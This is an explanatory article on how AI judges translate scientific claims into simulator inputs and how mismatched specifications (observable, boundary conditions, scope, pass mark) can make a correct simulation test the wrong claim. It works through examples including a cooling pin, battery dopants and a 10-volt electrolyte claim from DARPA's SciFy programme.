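# Translating scientific claims into simulation inputs: how AI judges choose what to test, and how the choice can be checked

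## What does it mean to test a scientific claim by simulation?

A simulator is a program that computes how a physical system behaves from equations and inputs. Scientists and engineers routinely use simulators when a real experiment would be too slow or expensive, or when the system they want to study hasn't been built yet. An AI judge is an AI system that decides whether a claim made by a person or another model is true. Language models can now write simulation inputs and run the simulators themselves, so an AI judge can test a claim by simulation.

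The claim reaches the judge in ordinary language. DARPA's *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), a call for proposals by the US military's research agency, gives the example "Steel can maintain structural integrity up to 400 degrees Celsius." A simulator instead needs an input file, a text in its own format that specifies the steel's shape and properties, the heating and everything else the calculation requires. Most of the numbers in this file are not in the claim. The judge writes the file, runs the simulator and decides whether the result supports the claim.

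### Why a judge would run a simulator

A language model can judge a claim just by reading it and reasoning about it, but its fluent answer can mislead. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026), a study of how models assess scientific feasibility, warns that they may be brittle when evidence is incomplete and may produce confident explanations with no grounding. In *SMART*, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026) asked a small model whether deleting the gene JAM-A makes the gut less permeable. The model said yes and cited "studies", although the deletion makes the gut more permeable. They also found that models reasoning step by step often rejected a claim only because they lacked evidence for it. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, this happened in 23 to 78 percent of cases.

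A computed result, such as the stress in a heated beam, does not depend on how persuasively the claim is argued. This matters more as models write more scientific text, and DARPA cites the prospect of a fast and compelling generator of inaccurate science as a reason for its programme. But the judge still reads the author's wording when it chooses what to calculate, so persuasive writing could still influence that choice.

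Simulation can also be applied to claims that a human overseer cannot check by reading. For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten materials scientists to write claims and rate one another's. Even within a single sub-field, the experts tended to write claims too specialised for a colleague to rate with confidence, and the organisers had to ask for claims that another expert could reasonably assess. Many of the infeasible claims concerned materials that nobody had made. An expert would raise the share of one element in an alloy past the point where the metal turns brittle, then claim to have used it where a ductile metal was required. There is usually no literature on such a material, but a simulator can at least take its composition as an input.

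In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026), agents break a task into subgoals, design controlled experiments inside a detailed simulation of physical and chemical processes, and draw conclusions from the outcomes. *SimulRAG* (2025) splits a model's answer into small claims, estimates a confidence for each, and checks those that are both uncertain and within the simulator's scope against the simulator's output. It corrects these claims where needed and sets their confidence to 1, which assumes that the simulation addressed the claim.

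### What simulators take in and return

Four kinds of simulator cover much of what a judge of physical claims would use.

Programs for fluid flow compute how air, water or another fluid moves. NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation*, a guide for aerospace engineers, describes many choices that the user of such a program must make. The user decides whether to model the geometry in two dimensions or three, whether the flow is steady or changes with time, whether to include viscosity, and which approximate model of turbulence to apply. The user also chooses how to model the air itself. A simple gas law is adequate at moderate temperatures, but above roughly 700 kelvin the user may need a more elaborate one, and above 2,000 kelvin the air's chemical reactions may matter. The user must also supply boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges of the simulated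 region, such as the speed of the air flowing in. The program returns velocity, pressure and temperature throughout the region, from which an engineer can calculate drag or heating.

Programs that simulate heat and stress in solids usually divide an object into many small pieces and solve the equations across all of them. The programs take as input the object's shape, the stiffness, strength and heat conductivity of its material, the loads on it, and boundary conditions such as a clamped end or a surface held at a fixed temperature. They return the temperature, deformation and stress at each point.

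Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of individual atoms. The input gives their starting positions, the temperature and pressure, the length of the run and a force field, which is a set of formulas and fitted constants for calculating the forces between atoms. The program moves the atoms forward in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second and returns their paths. A researcher can use these paths to compute a density or a rate of diffusion, or to see whether a crystal melts. Because people fit force fields to particular substances and conditions, one that works well for liquid water may be useless for steel.

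Density functional theory (DFT) works at a finer level still, using quantum mechanics to compute the energy and electronic structure of molecules and solids. The input consists of the atoms, their positions, and a chosen approximation for how the electrons affect one another. The output includes the total energy and, for a solid, quantities such as the band gap, which largely determines what light a solar cell can absorb. DFT needs no force field, but it takes so much computation that most calculations are limited to hundreds of atoms, while molecular dynamics can handle millions.

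AI agents already operate several of these programs. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, describes AtomAgents, which designs alloys with the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS, and ADAM, which uses PySCF for DFT. The programs return stresses, temperatures, atomic positions and energies, but not "structural integrity", so somebody has to decide which of these quantities will represent the words in the claim.

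### Three questions about a simulation result

Engineers who assess simulations have long distinguished verification, which checks whether the program solved its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the equations describe reality. Roache (1998) adopted a short form of the distinction from earlier writers, "solving the equations right" as against "solving the right equations". The NPARC Alliance recommends comparing the program's results with exact mathematical results for verification and with experiments for validation. Verification covers errors caused by a time step that is too long or a grid too coarse to capture the flow.

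A result can pass both examinations and still be of no use if the judge chose the wrong problem to solve for the claim. Suppose a judge tests the steel claim by simulating a beam that carries no load, and finds that it keeps its shape when heated to 400 degrees for an hour. The program may have solved the equations to six digits, and the material data may match laboratory measurements. But the result has little bearing on a steel column that holds up a building at 400 degrees for ten years, because metal under a sustained load at high temperature can slowly deform, a process called creep. The beam calculation cannot show which of these two situations the claim was about.

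Balci (1998), in *Verification, Validation and Testing*, calls solving the wrong problem in a simulation study a Type III error. He distinguishes it from the more familiar errors of rejecting results that are good enough (Type I) and accepting results that are invalid (Type II). He traces the Type III error to the start of a study, when an analyst turns the problem a client has communicated into a formulated problem precise enough to work on. He writes that the communicated problem is "rarely clear, specific, or organized".

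Balci's running example is a road junction in Blacksburg, Virginia, where drivers had complained of long waits at rush hour. The contractor looked for an operating policy that would reduce the average rush-hour wait on each path through the junction to an acceptable level. The model left out pedestrians and bicycles because their effect on the traffic was negligible. The contractor then compared three timings of the lights, with 30 runs for each and data on 10,000 vehicles per run. No timing shortened the wait on every path, but one gave acceptable waits on all of them, and the town adopted it. This study suited the drivers' complaint. If pedestrians had complained about crossing the road, the same model would have produced the same waiting times for vehicles, just as accurately, but those times would not have addressed the complaint.

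In his lecture slides *Problem Formulation*, Balci distinguishes a formulated problem that misses the real one entirely from one that contains only part of it, and counts both as Type III errors. The partial miss is probably the greater danger for an AI judge, because a simulation of the right metal without its load looks like a test of the claim, whereas the wrong metal would look odd to anyone who opened the file. One warning sign he lists is that a solution technique influenced how the problem was formulated. In the 1998 chapter, he observes that analysts sometimes choose simulation because it is the only technique they can handle. A judge with only one simulator is in much the same position, and may reduce the claim to what that simulator can test.

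The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, also ties a model to a particular question. Its slides define a model's "context of use" as its role and scope in answering the question of interest. A company that submits a model to a regulator can state its question, and the contractor in Blacksburg could go back to the town and ask, but an AI judge assessing a rival's press release often has only the sentence that makes the claim.

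### A real setting: DARPA's SciFy programme

The steel claim comes from DARPA's Scientific Feasibility programme (SciFy), where this situation is routine. SciFy, which opened to proposals in March 2024, aims to develop computational methods for measuring how feasible a claimed scientific or technological capability is. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* illustrates the need for such methods with a late 2022 claim by Chinese researchers that the fairly basic quantum computers of the day could, hypothetically, break encryption. The claim caused alarm even though some experts doubted it. Costello and colleagues call a claim feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current knowledge and technology. Experts rate each claim from −2 (extremely unlikely to be feasible) to +2 (extremely likely).

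The programme rests on the idea that software can break a claim into parts and check them. Scientific American gives the example of a country announcing armour made from a self-repairing material. For the armour to work, the material must stay solid in both the tropics and the polar tundra. If the literature, or a simulation of the material's properties, indicates that it would be liquid on a hot day, the claim fails.

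Simulation is one tool among several in this work. *SciFy*, DARPA's public description of the programme, lists simulation results alongside existing technology, scientific principles, data, software and industry standards as things an assessment may draw on. The teams use different tools. A group led by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) splits a claim into sub-claims and applies a wide range of evidence and reasoning to each. Its leader, Frank Ferraro, compares the system to a woodworking shop, where one learns which tool suits which job. His own paper with Vallurupalli uses no simulation. Its system generates pairs of opposing statements about the things in a claim and checks them against a model's knowledge or a web search. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) describes its system, FARSCAPE, in *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026). FARSCAPE assigns sub-claims to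 as many as 16 agents, which search the literature, test the claim against established physics and build formal chains of reasoning. A main agent then reconciles their findings, and a human analyst oversees the process.

SciFy runs for 32 months and has three technical sprints, on materials science, artificial intelligence and quantum computing. In the materials sprint, the teams had 48 hours for what GTRI describes as more than 200 doctoral-level problems. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which evaluates the teams, compared their ratings and reasoning with those of human experts. According to Scientific American, all the teams reached "moderate" agreement with the experts, which was DARPA's goal. The 2024 call set the target for this sprint at a kappa of 0.4, rising to 0.6 and then 0.8 in the later sprints. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than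 chance. Clayton Kerce, who leads FARSCAPE, recalls that the experts changed their own assessments 19 percent of the time after seeing the AI analysis. The reported agreement covers the teams' ratings, whatever tools produced them, so it does not measure how well the systems use simulators.

The experts did not always agree with each other either. SFBench, the set of 197 claims from this first evaluation, went through two rounds of rating. In the first, agreement between a claim's author and a second expert had a kappa of 0.56. Where they disagreed about whether a claim was feasible, the author revised the text and, if the feedback warranted it, the score. Agreement then rose to 0.74. Some of that gain may reflect changed minds, but Costello and colleagues had already learned in early trials that they had to control ambiguity, so they asked claim authors to state any assumption that other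 experts were unlikely to share and to replace phrases such as "low temperature" with exact values.

Claims outside a benchmark come without that editing, but a simulator needs a definite value even if the author gave none, so a correct simulator can return a correct answer to a different question. One SFBench claim states that certain alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum become superconducting at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin. The expert rated it −2 because iron, cobalt and nickel are magnetic at that temperature, and magnetism tends to break up the pairs of electrons that carry a superconducting current. Suppose a judge examined the alloy with DFT. Several widely used DFT programs, including VASP and Quantum ESPRESSO, leave magnetism out unless the input file turns it on. The run could finish without a warning, and its output could be accurate for an alloy with nonmagnetic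 iron, although the claim is about an alloy with magnetic iron.

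## How does a sentence become a simulation input?

A judge makes many decisions before a simulator runs, such as whether to switch magnetism on. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that sets up simulations of flow through porous rock from written descriptions. They say this requires selecting the governing equations, specifying how the materials behave, defining boundary and initial conditions, choosing the grid and solver settings, and settling whatever the description leaves open. They warn that settling the open points differently can produce models that are all physically valid but scientifically distinct.

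Their agent starts from a description of the model to run, but a judge starts from a claim and must also work out which model would test it and which result would support it. The claim "Doubling the length of an aluminium cooling pin nearly doubles the heat it sheds" is simple enough to take through every step by hand. A cooling pin is a metal rod with one end attached to something hot, such as the casing of a computer chip. Heat flows along the rod and escapes through its surface into the surrounding air or liquid.

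### Working out what the claim is

A claim is usually part of a longer text. A manufacturer might write that its long-pin cooler removes more heat and is therefore the best value on the market. A simulator can test only the claim about heat, so the judge has to separate it from the claim about value. The judge then has to restore any missing context from the surrounding text, because the context may change the answer. For example, the claim is about a pin in still air if the previous paragraph describes a sealed box with no fan, but about a pin in flowing liquid if that paragraph describes a pump and coolant.

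The judge also has to identify the claim's logical type, which determines how many simulations it needs and what their results can establish.

| Type | Example | What simulations can establish |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | Every structural steel keeps half its strength at 400 °C | One counterexample refutes the claim. Successes support it but can't prove it unless they cover every case. |
| Some case | Some alloy of these five metals superconducts at 5 kelvin | One success supports the claim. A failure rules out only the alloy in that run. |
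| Comparison | This alloy conducts heat better than that one | The judge needs both alloys under the same conditions. |
| Cause | Adding chromium makes this steel stronger | The judge must change the chromium and keep everything else the same. |
| Feasibility | A pump of this size can cool the reactor | The judge must look for a design that works. One bad design proves little. |

The pin claim compares two lengths and attributes the extra heat to the extra length, so the judge needs two runs that differ only in pin length. The wording doesn't specify whether the claim covers every aluminium pin. If it does, a single pin that sheds no extra heat when its length is doubled would refute it, and such pins are easy to find in fast-flowing water. An engineer would more likely read the sentence as a rule of thumb for ordinary pins in air, in which case a pin in water is irrelevant. The calculation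 below uses the rule-of-thumb reading.

### Choosing the observable and the physical model

The observable is the quantity the judge reads off the simulation. For the pin, the obvious choice is the heat flowing from the wall into the pin, in watts, once temperatures have stopped changing. MIT course notes on the same problem also treat the heat removed from the wall as the quantity of interest. Because the claim is about doubling, the judge needs to measure this heat flow for both lengths and take the ratio of the two values.

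Other observables would be reasonable in other contexts. Someone designing a computer may care how much cooler the chip runs, and someone designing a drone may care about heat shed per gram of metal. Doubling the length would affect each differently. The choice is harder for "structural integrity" in the steel claim, which could mean that the beam doesn't break or that it sags by less than some limit.

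The physical model determines which effects the simulation includes. In a simple model of the pin, heat conducts along the metal and leaves through the sides at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between the metal and the air. The constant of proportionality is the heat-transfer coefficient, *h*, the number of watts that leave each square metre of surface per degree of difference. In this model, *h* represents the air's entire effect on the pin's heat loss, apart from the air's temperature. A more elaborate model would also simulate the moving air, and would calculate *h* instead of taking it as an input.

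The simple model also assumes that the temperature varies along the pin but hardly at all across it. Engineers check this by comparing how easily heat crosses the metal with how easily it leaves the surface. For a thin aluminium pin in air, heat crosses the metal thousands of times more easily, so the assumption is safe, but it might not be for a thick plastic rod.

### Fixing the system, its surroundings and the pass mark

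The claim gives a material and a change in length but little else. Suppose the judge chooses a round pin 5 mm in diameter, 50 mm long in the first run and 100 mm in the second. Aluminium's thermal conductivity, *k*, depends on the alloy. *A Heat Transfer Textbook* (Lienhard and Lienhard, 2024, hosted by MIT) uses 205 watts per metre per kelvin in an example with a rod and 165 in one with a freezer door. The judge might reasonably use 200.

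The value of *h* is much less certain. The textbook gives about 4 watts per square metre per kelvin for a wall in still air and 29 for a thin hot wire. It gives 590 for water flowing over a small plate at 2 metres per second, and 34,500 for water rushing through a narrow tube. Reasonable values span about six orders of magnitude across all situations. The book says not to use its table in calculations, because each entry depends on details such as surface roughness. For a pin in still air, 10 is a plausible value.

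The judge next chooses the boundary conditions. At the wall end, it could fix the temperature, say at 80 °C with air at 20 °C. Fixing the heat that the chip feeds into the pin sounds just as realistic, but it would make the test useless. Once temperatures settle, a pin must shed exactly as much heat as it receives, so pins of both lengths would shed the same amount and the ratio would be exactly 1. The longer pin's benefit would appear as a cooler chip instead. At the tip, the judge has to decide whether heat can escape and how. The initial temperatures don't affect the settled result, though they would matter if the claim were about the first minute after switching on.

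The judge then needs a pass mark for "nearly doubles". It could require a ratio of at least 1.8, which is 10 percent below double. Another judge might require 1.9, and the sentence is too vague to show which is right. Setting the mark before running the simulation helps, because a judge that has already seen the ratio could choose a mark to fit the verdict it expects.

Finally, the judge writes the input file. This step is partly clerical, but a mistake can undo careful work in the earlier steps. The file has to express lengths in the simulator's units and attach each boundary condition to the correct surface. If the judge swaps the labels of the tip and the side, the program will simulate a pin that loses heat only through its tip.

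### The six-part specification

The full set of choices makes up the specification. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, proposes a standard format for specifications called spec.md, a text file with six mandatory sections that doesn't depend on any particular simulator. In Yang's system, one AI agent turns a request in ordinary language into a spec.md file, a second, called the Judge Agent, checks the file, and a third writes and runs the code. The Judge Agent assesses whether a calculation is sound, not whether a claim is true.

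For the cooling pin, the six sections could contain the following.

| Section | What it contains | Cooling pin |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The region or object to simulate | A round rod, 5 mm in diameter, 50 mm long and then 100 mm |
| Equations | The physical laws and the values of their parameters | Conduction along the rod and heat loss through its side, with *k* = 200 and *h* = 10 |
| Boundary conditions | What happens at the edges | Wall end at 80 °C, air at 20 °C, no heat through the tip |
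| Initial conditions | The starting state, or the solver's first guess | The whole rod at 20 °C, as a first guess |
| Observables | The quantities to compute | Heat entering at the wall for each length, and the ratio |
| Tolerance | How accurate the answer must be | Error in each heat flow below 1 percent |

A file like this records a calculation clearly enough that anyone could rerun it in another program or object to setting *h* to 10. But the table above has no place for the sentence about cooling pins, so a reader who has only the file can't tell whether the claim was about still air, pumped water or the temperature of a chip. Yang writes that the six fields leave no ambiguity about what somebody asked or what counts as a correct answer, which is too strong for a judge testing claims.

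The file also omits the reasons for the choices. It records that no heat passes through the tip, but not whether the claim's author stated this, the judge worked it out, or the judge copied it from a textbook exercise. A reviewer needs to know which, because the judge shouldn't change a condition the author stated, but if the judge assumed it, the reviewer should ask what happens under other assumptions.

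The tolerance section usually limits how far the computed answer may be from the exact one. Yang's examples include a relative error of at most 5 percent in the average speed of a turbulent flow. A pin calculation could be accurate to 1 percent and still give a ratio of 1.2, in which case the claim would fail even though the simulation succeeded. When Yang extends the format to quality control for hospital scanners, the tolerance section contains pass and fail limits, so it can also hold a pass mark for a claim if someone adds one.

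The format also doesn't require a judge to record the claim or the reasons for each choice, although the formal grammar allows extra sections with any name, and a judge could use these to quote the claim and justify each choice. A file counts as valid if each of the six sections has at least one entry, the tolerance includes a number and the equations include a mathematical expression, so a file that specifies the wrong boundary condition can still be valid. Yang acknowledges that the system's guarantee on numerical error holds only if the specification is correct.

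An omission can be just as hard to see. When an astrophysicist asked Yang's system about gas falling onto a compact object such as a black hole, its answer matched the classical solution to within 0.3 percent but left out relativistic corrections, which the astrophysicist hadn't mentioned.

### Calculating the pin's heat

The pin is simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Let θ be the difference in temperature between the air and the metal at a distance *x* from the wall. In any thin slice of the pin, the heat that arrives along the rod must either continue along it or leave through the side. Writing this balance as an equation gives

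d²θ/dx² = m²θ, where m = √(4h/kD)

and *D* is the diameter. A large *m* means that heat leaves through the side easily compared with how well it travels along the rod, so the pin cools off within a short distance of the wall.

The solutions of this equation are combinations of a growing and a decaying exponential, and the boundary conditions determine the combination. Suppose the wall end is a fixed θ₀ degrees hotter than the air and no heat passes through the tip. Then the temperature difference along a pin of length *L* is

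θ = θ₀ cosh(m(L − x)) / cosh(mL).

The heat entering the pin is the conductivity times the cross-sectional area times the steepness of the temperature drop at the wall. This gives

Q = M tanh(mL),

where *M* depends on θ₀, *h*, *k* and *D* but not on the length. It therefore cancels when the judge divides the heat from the long pin by the heat from the short one, and the choice of 80 °C for the wall makes no difference to the ratio. The function tanh is almost proportional to its argument for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. Doubling a short pin therefore nearly doubles the heat, and doubling a very long one achieves almost nothing.

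With *h* = 10, *m* is √(4 × 10 / (200 × 0.005)), or about 6.32 per metre. *mL* is then 0.316 for the 50 mm pin and 0.632 for the 100 mm pin. The tanh values are 0.306 and 0.560, and their ratio is 1.83. This is above the pass mark of 1.8, so the verdict is that the simulation supports the claim.

Real tips lose some heat, so the insulated tip is itself an approximation. *Heat Transfer Equation Sheet* (Hill, 2015) gives the formula for a tip that loses heat to the air at the same rate as the sides. Using this formula lowers the ratio to 1.80, which still just passes. For a thicker aluminium rod in moving air, the MIT textbook gives a tip temperature of 114.7 °C with the insulated-tip approximation and 111.4 °C without it, and describes the difference as smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

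### One claim, three verdicts

Suppose two other judges specify the test differently. One assumes the pin sits in flowing water and sets *h* to 1,000. The other keeps *h* at 10 but fixes the tip at the temperature of the air, perhaps reasoning that the tip must be as cool as the air around it. With the wall at 80 °C and the fluid at 20 °C, the three specifications give these results.

| Specification | Heat, 50 mm pin | Heat, 100 mm pin | Ratio | Verdict |
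|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 10, insulated tip | 0.46 W | 0.83 W | 1.83 | Supported |
| *h* = 1,000, insulated tip | 14.8 W | 14.9 W | 1.00 | Refuted |
| *h* = 10, tip at air temperature | 4.87 W | 2.66 W | 0.55 | Refuted |

In water, *m* rises to 63.2 per metre, and *mL* is 3.16 for the shorter pin. The MIT textbook advises against making a pin longer than about 3/*m*, because the extra metal adds cost without removing more heat. This limit is 474 mm in still air but 47 mm in water, so even the shorter pin exceeds it in water. The water calculation is therefore correct for a pin in water, but whether it bears on the claim depends entirely on the context that the judge restored at the start. The verdict changes at some value of *h* between 10 and 1,000.

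Fixing the tip at air temperature is a mistake in still air because it makes the tip an unrealistically strong heat sink. In the 50 mm pin, about 95 percent of the heat, roughly 4.6 watts, leaves through the tip's 20 square millimetres. Still air could remove only about 0.01 watts through that surface, even if the tip were as hot as the wall. Lengthening the pin moves the tip further from the wall, so less heat reaches it and the total falls by almost half. Hill's formula for a tip at a set temperature gives the heat as M / tanh(mL), so the ratio is 0.306 / 0.560, or 0.55.

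The mistake is understandable, because the tip of a very long pin is close to air temperature. It's also harmless in the water case, where the heat leaves the pin before reaching the tip and the ratio is 1.00 under either condition. A judge that used this boundary condition successfully for one pin could easily reuse it for another where it reverses the answer.

All three calculations solve their equations correctly. They also conserve energy, since the heat entering at the wall equals the heat leaving through the side and tip. Lie and colleagues use a simulator that completes a run only if mass is conserved to within a set tolerance, and they treat a finished run as evidence that the model is physically valid. All three pin calculations would pass an equivalent check on energy. Lie and colleagues recognise that a finished run doesn't show whether the model represents what the user meant.

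### A claim about atoms

Claims about materials at the atomic scale go through the same steps, but the choices are more technical and harder to check by hand. One such claim is that a dopant, a small amount of an added element, helps lithium move through a battery material. Lithium ions move by hopping between sites in the crystal, and the migration barrier is the energy an ion needs to make a hop. *High-Throughput NEB for Li-Ion Conductor Discovery via Fine-Tuned CHGNet Potential* (2025) reports that replacing some of the magnesium in LiMgPO₄ with aluminium lowered the migration barrier to 0.38 electronvolts.

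A judge could test this claim with DFT and the nudged elastic band method. The judge supplies one structure of the crystal with the ion at its starting site and another with the ion at its destination, then places a series of intermediate snapshots between them. The program adjusts the snapshots until they settle onto the lowest-energy route between the two sites. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) calculates the barrier by subtracting the average energy of the start and end states from the highest energy along this route. Subtracting the energy of the starting state alone gives a different barrier whenever the two ends have different energies, as they may if one of them is next to a dopant.

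The judge also has to decide what to compare the doped crystal with. An aluminium ion carries one more positive charge than the magnesium ion it replaces, and the crystal can compensate by losing a lithium ion, which leaves an empty site for other lithium ions to hop into. The lithium study used dopants to create these empty sites, because the undoped materials had low migration barriers but needed a lot of energy to form them. Putting an empty site in both crystals tests whether aluminium makes each hop easier, while putting one only in the doped crystal mostly tests whether empty sites help. The word "barrier" in a press release could refer to either effect.

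At least four further choices can affect the result.

DFT programs usually simulate a small block of crystal, called a cell, that repeats in every direction. Replacing one magnesium atom in a cell that contains four gives a doping level of 25 percent, while replacing one in 32 gives about 3 percent. Using a larger cell with one dopant therefore changes the material being simulated, and also reduces the dopant's influence on its own repeated copies.

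**Charge state.** The judge can make an empty site by removing a lithium atom along with its electron, or by removing only the positive ion and spreading a uniform compensating charge through the block. *Ionic Transport in Potential Coating Materials for Mg Batteries* (2019) compared magnesium barriers calculated with and without this background charge. It recommends a more elaborate procedure when the charge distorts the crystal into an unphysical structure.

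A **functional** is DFT's approximation of how electrons affect one another. *Upscaling from ab initio atomistic simulations to electrode scale* (2025) describes a sodium battery material whose calculated barrier ranges from about 0.25 to 0.5 electronvolts for the same structure, depending on the functional. In *A literature-derived dataset of migration barriers for quantifying ionic transport* (2025), the SCAN functional came closer to experiment on average than its alternatives, but its calculations take more computing time and sometimes fail to converge. The GGA family takes less computing time and was good enough for quick, qualitative estimates.

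**Path.** Ions can usually move through a crystal by several routes, and a dopant may make one route easier and another harder. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* examined every distinct hop shorter than 5 ångströms (half a nanometre). Ions can also hop in groups, and *Modeling and theoretical design of next-generation lithium metal batteries* (2024) describes simulations in which a group of lithium ions faced a much lower barrier than a single ion. The sodium study points out that researchers have to construct these group movements by hand, which can bias the result towards the route they had in mind.

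Researchers often explain choices like these in their papers. *Phase stability and ionic transport in post-spinel CaV₂O₄ cathode* (2026) says it used GGA for its barriers because of the trade-off between computing time and accuracy, and because GGA captures qualitative trends well. A spec.md file could record the functional under its equations, but the explanation would need a section of its own. The explanation matters to a judge because a functional that is good for trends may be adequate for testing the claim that a dopant lowers the barrier, but not the claim that it lowers the barrier to 0.38 electronvolts.

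The judge also has to decide how large a drop counts as a pass. Taken literally, "lowers" includes a drop of a thousandth of an electronvolt, which would have no practical effect. A judge might set the threshold at 0.06 electronvolts, because a drop of that size makes hopping about ten times faster at room temperature, other things being equal. But the choice of functional produced a spread about four times as large in the sodium material. The judge should therefore use the same functional for the doped and undoped crystals, since some of the error may cancel, and shouldn't compare its doped result with an undoped value from another paper.

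## In what ways can the simulation test a different claim?

The judge that put the cooling pin in water got a correct result, but for a different pin from the one in the claim. A specification can depart from a claim in at least seven ways: scope, observable, conditions, system, comparison, mechanism or pass mark. A judge can't avoid every departure, because all simulations simplify. Many departures are harmless, but they matter when they could change the verdict.

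### A battery that runs at ten volts

According to Scientific American, one claim the SciFy teams had to evaluate was that fluorine-containing additives in a liquid electrolyte let lithium-ion batteries "cycle up to 10 V". The electrolyte carries lithium ions between the battery's two electrodes, and cycling means charging and discharging repeatedly. If the voltage is too high, the positive electrode oxidises the electrolyte, pulling electrons out of its molecules, and the liquid breaks down. LG Energy Solution's *Battery Glossary Potential Window* (2026) says that ordinary electrolyte stays relatively stable up to about 4.2 or 4.3 V, so 10 V is more than double that.

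One way to test this with little compute is to take one additive molecule and use DFT to calculate its oxidation potential, the voltage at which it loses an electron. Suppose the result is 10.5 volts. The additive might then survive in the battery, but the calculation doesn't show whether the solvent that makes up most of the liquid and the salt dissolved in it would also survive, or whether any positive electrode can store and release lithium at 10 volts, and the battery needs all of these.

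A low oxidation potential wouldn't show that an additive is ineffective either, because some additives work by breaking down early and leaving a protective film on the electrode. Computing one molecule's oxidation potential therefore tests at most a necessary condition for an additive to work, and film-forming additives don't need to meet that condition.

### Seven kinds of departure

The one-molecule test changes the observable, because the claim is about surviving repeated charging and the judge computes an oxidation potential. Researchers often replace that potential with the energy of the molecule's most loosely held electron, which DFT programs report routinely. Peljo and Girault (2018), in *Electrochemical potential window of battery electrolytes*, describe a widespread misconception that such orbital energies give the range of voltages an electrolyte can withstand. The limit depends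 on the difference in free energy between the molecule and its reaction product, which can differ from the orbital energy by several electronvolts. For a reaction that transfers one electron, an error of one electronvolt is an error of one volt.

Simulating the molecule alone in a vacuum also changes the conditions of the test. Peljo and Girault report that the presence of other molecules can widen the discrepancy to as much as 4 electronvolts, about the whole voltage of an ordinary cell. *Predicting Electrolyte Redox Potential Trends through Long-Range Electrostatics and Configuration Ensembles*, by Alam, Patel and colleagues, instead combines molecular dynamics with quantum mechanics to simulate electrolyte molecules in their surroundings. Bar-Ilan University's summary of the work, *Rethinking Redox Predictions for Better Batteries*, says that the molecules' tendency to gain or lose electrons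 changes dramatically once the calculation accounts for the solvent and long-range electrical forces.

A judge might respond by simulating the whole liquid with molecular dynamics, but leave out the mechanism the claim depends on. Many force fields treat chemical bonds as springs that stretch but never break. With such a force field, the simulated electrolyte would stay intact at 10 volts or even 100, because the simulation can't represent the reactions that would destroy it. The same force field might be good for computing how fast ions drift through the liquid. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives a similar example from climate science. Some climate models have a "slab ocean" with no internal dynamics, so nobody can use them to learn how ocean dynamics will change as greenhouse gases accumulate.

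Scope is harder to determine, because the claim refers to "additives" and "chemistries" without specifying how many of each. If it means that fluorinated additives work in general, one success is weak evidence. Sirirat, Janprakhon and colleagues (2026), in *When Fluorination Becomes Inactive*, study how these widely used additives can lose their effect in nickel-rich batteries, so a result from one kind of cell may not apply to another. But if the claim means only that somebody could build such a battery, one working combination is enough.

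A judge can also simulate the wrong system or geometry. Parker describes how scientists may test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor before any leak occurs, by checking it against releases of other materials elsewhere. If those sites have simple terrain and the reactor's surroundings are more complex, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work for the reactor. A judge would create the same mismatch if it simulated flat ground to test a claim about a leak in a mountain valley.

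The change can be harder to notice in a metal. Costello and colleagues give the models they test a worked example, the claim that adding gallium makes an iron alloy tougher (more resistant to fracture). The rating in the model answer is −2. Gallium melts at 29.8 °C, and the liquid metal spreads along the boundaries between the alloy's small crystals, making the alloy easier to fracture. A judge that ran DFT on a single perfect crystal would leave out these boundaries, so it could calculate gallium's effect on the crystal accurately and still miss the reason the claim fails.

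The gallium claim is also a comparison, so it needs a baseline. The natural baseline is the same alloy, made the same way, without gallium. If the judge uses pure iron instead, perhaps because a reference value is easy to find, the difference will include the effects of every other element in the alloy.

Finally, the judge can set the wrong pass mark. One SFBench claim says that an aluminium alloy can keep its grains at 10 microns or less while it is hot and stretching, "enabling elongation beyond 300%" without losing ductility too soon. A judge that accepted 200 percent would be testing a weaker claim. The expert who rated this claim +2 mentioned only the grains, saying that commercial alloys already reach 10 microns and the additions shouldn't enlarge them. This may be fair shorthand between specialists, since fine grains help a metal stretch that far. But a judge that simulated only grain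 growth would have changed the observable and left the 300 percent elongation untested.

The battery claim states a voltage but no number of cycles. Depending on the judge's pass mark, a cell that lasted only two charges might count as a success, even though it would be impractical for a drone.

### What a single run can establish

Even when the specification matches the claim perfectly, a run supports only a limited conclusion. The table compares what one supporting run and one contrary run can show for the logical types already described and three more. It assumes that the simulator is accurate and that the specification matches the claim. For comparative and causal claims, a "run" means a pair of simulations.

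| Type of claim | Example | One supporting run | One contrary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | Every fluorinated additive raises the voltage limit | Supports it for one additive | Refutes it |
| General tendency | Fluorinated additives usually raise the limit | Adds one case to a sample | Adds one case; exceptions are expected |
| Some case, or feasibility | A fluorinated additive can let a battery cycle at 10 V | Establishes it, if the run covers every part of the claim | Rules out one additive in one design |
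| Comparison | Additive X protects better than additive Y | Supports the ranking in those conditions | Refutes the ranking in those conditions |
| Cause | The fluorine is what protects the electrolyte | Shows that fluorine makes a difference in that case | Counts against it, though something else may mask the effect |
| Threshold | This cell keeps 80% of its capacity after 500 cycles | Supports it if the margin exceeds the error | Refutes it if the shortfall exceeds the error |
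| Necessary condition | The solvent must survive at 10 V | Removes one obstacle to the larger claim | Refutes the larger claim, if the condition really is necessary |

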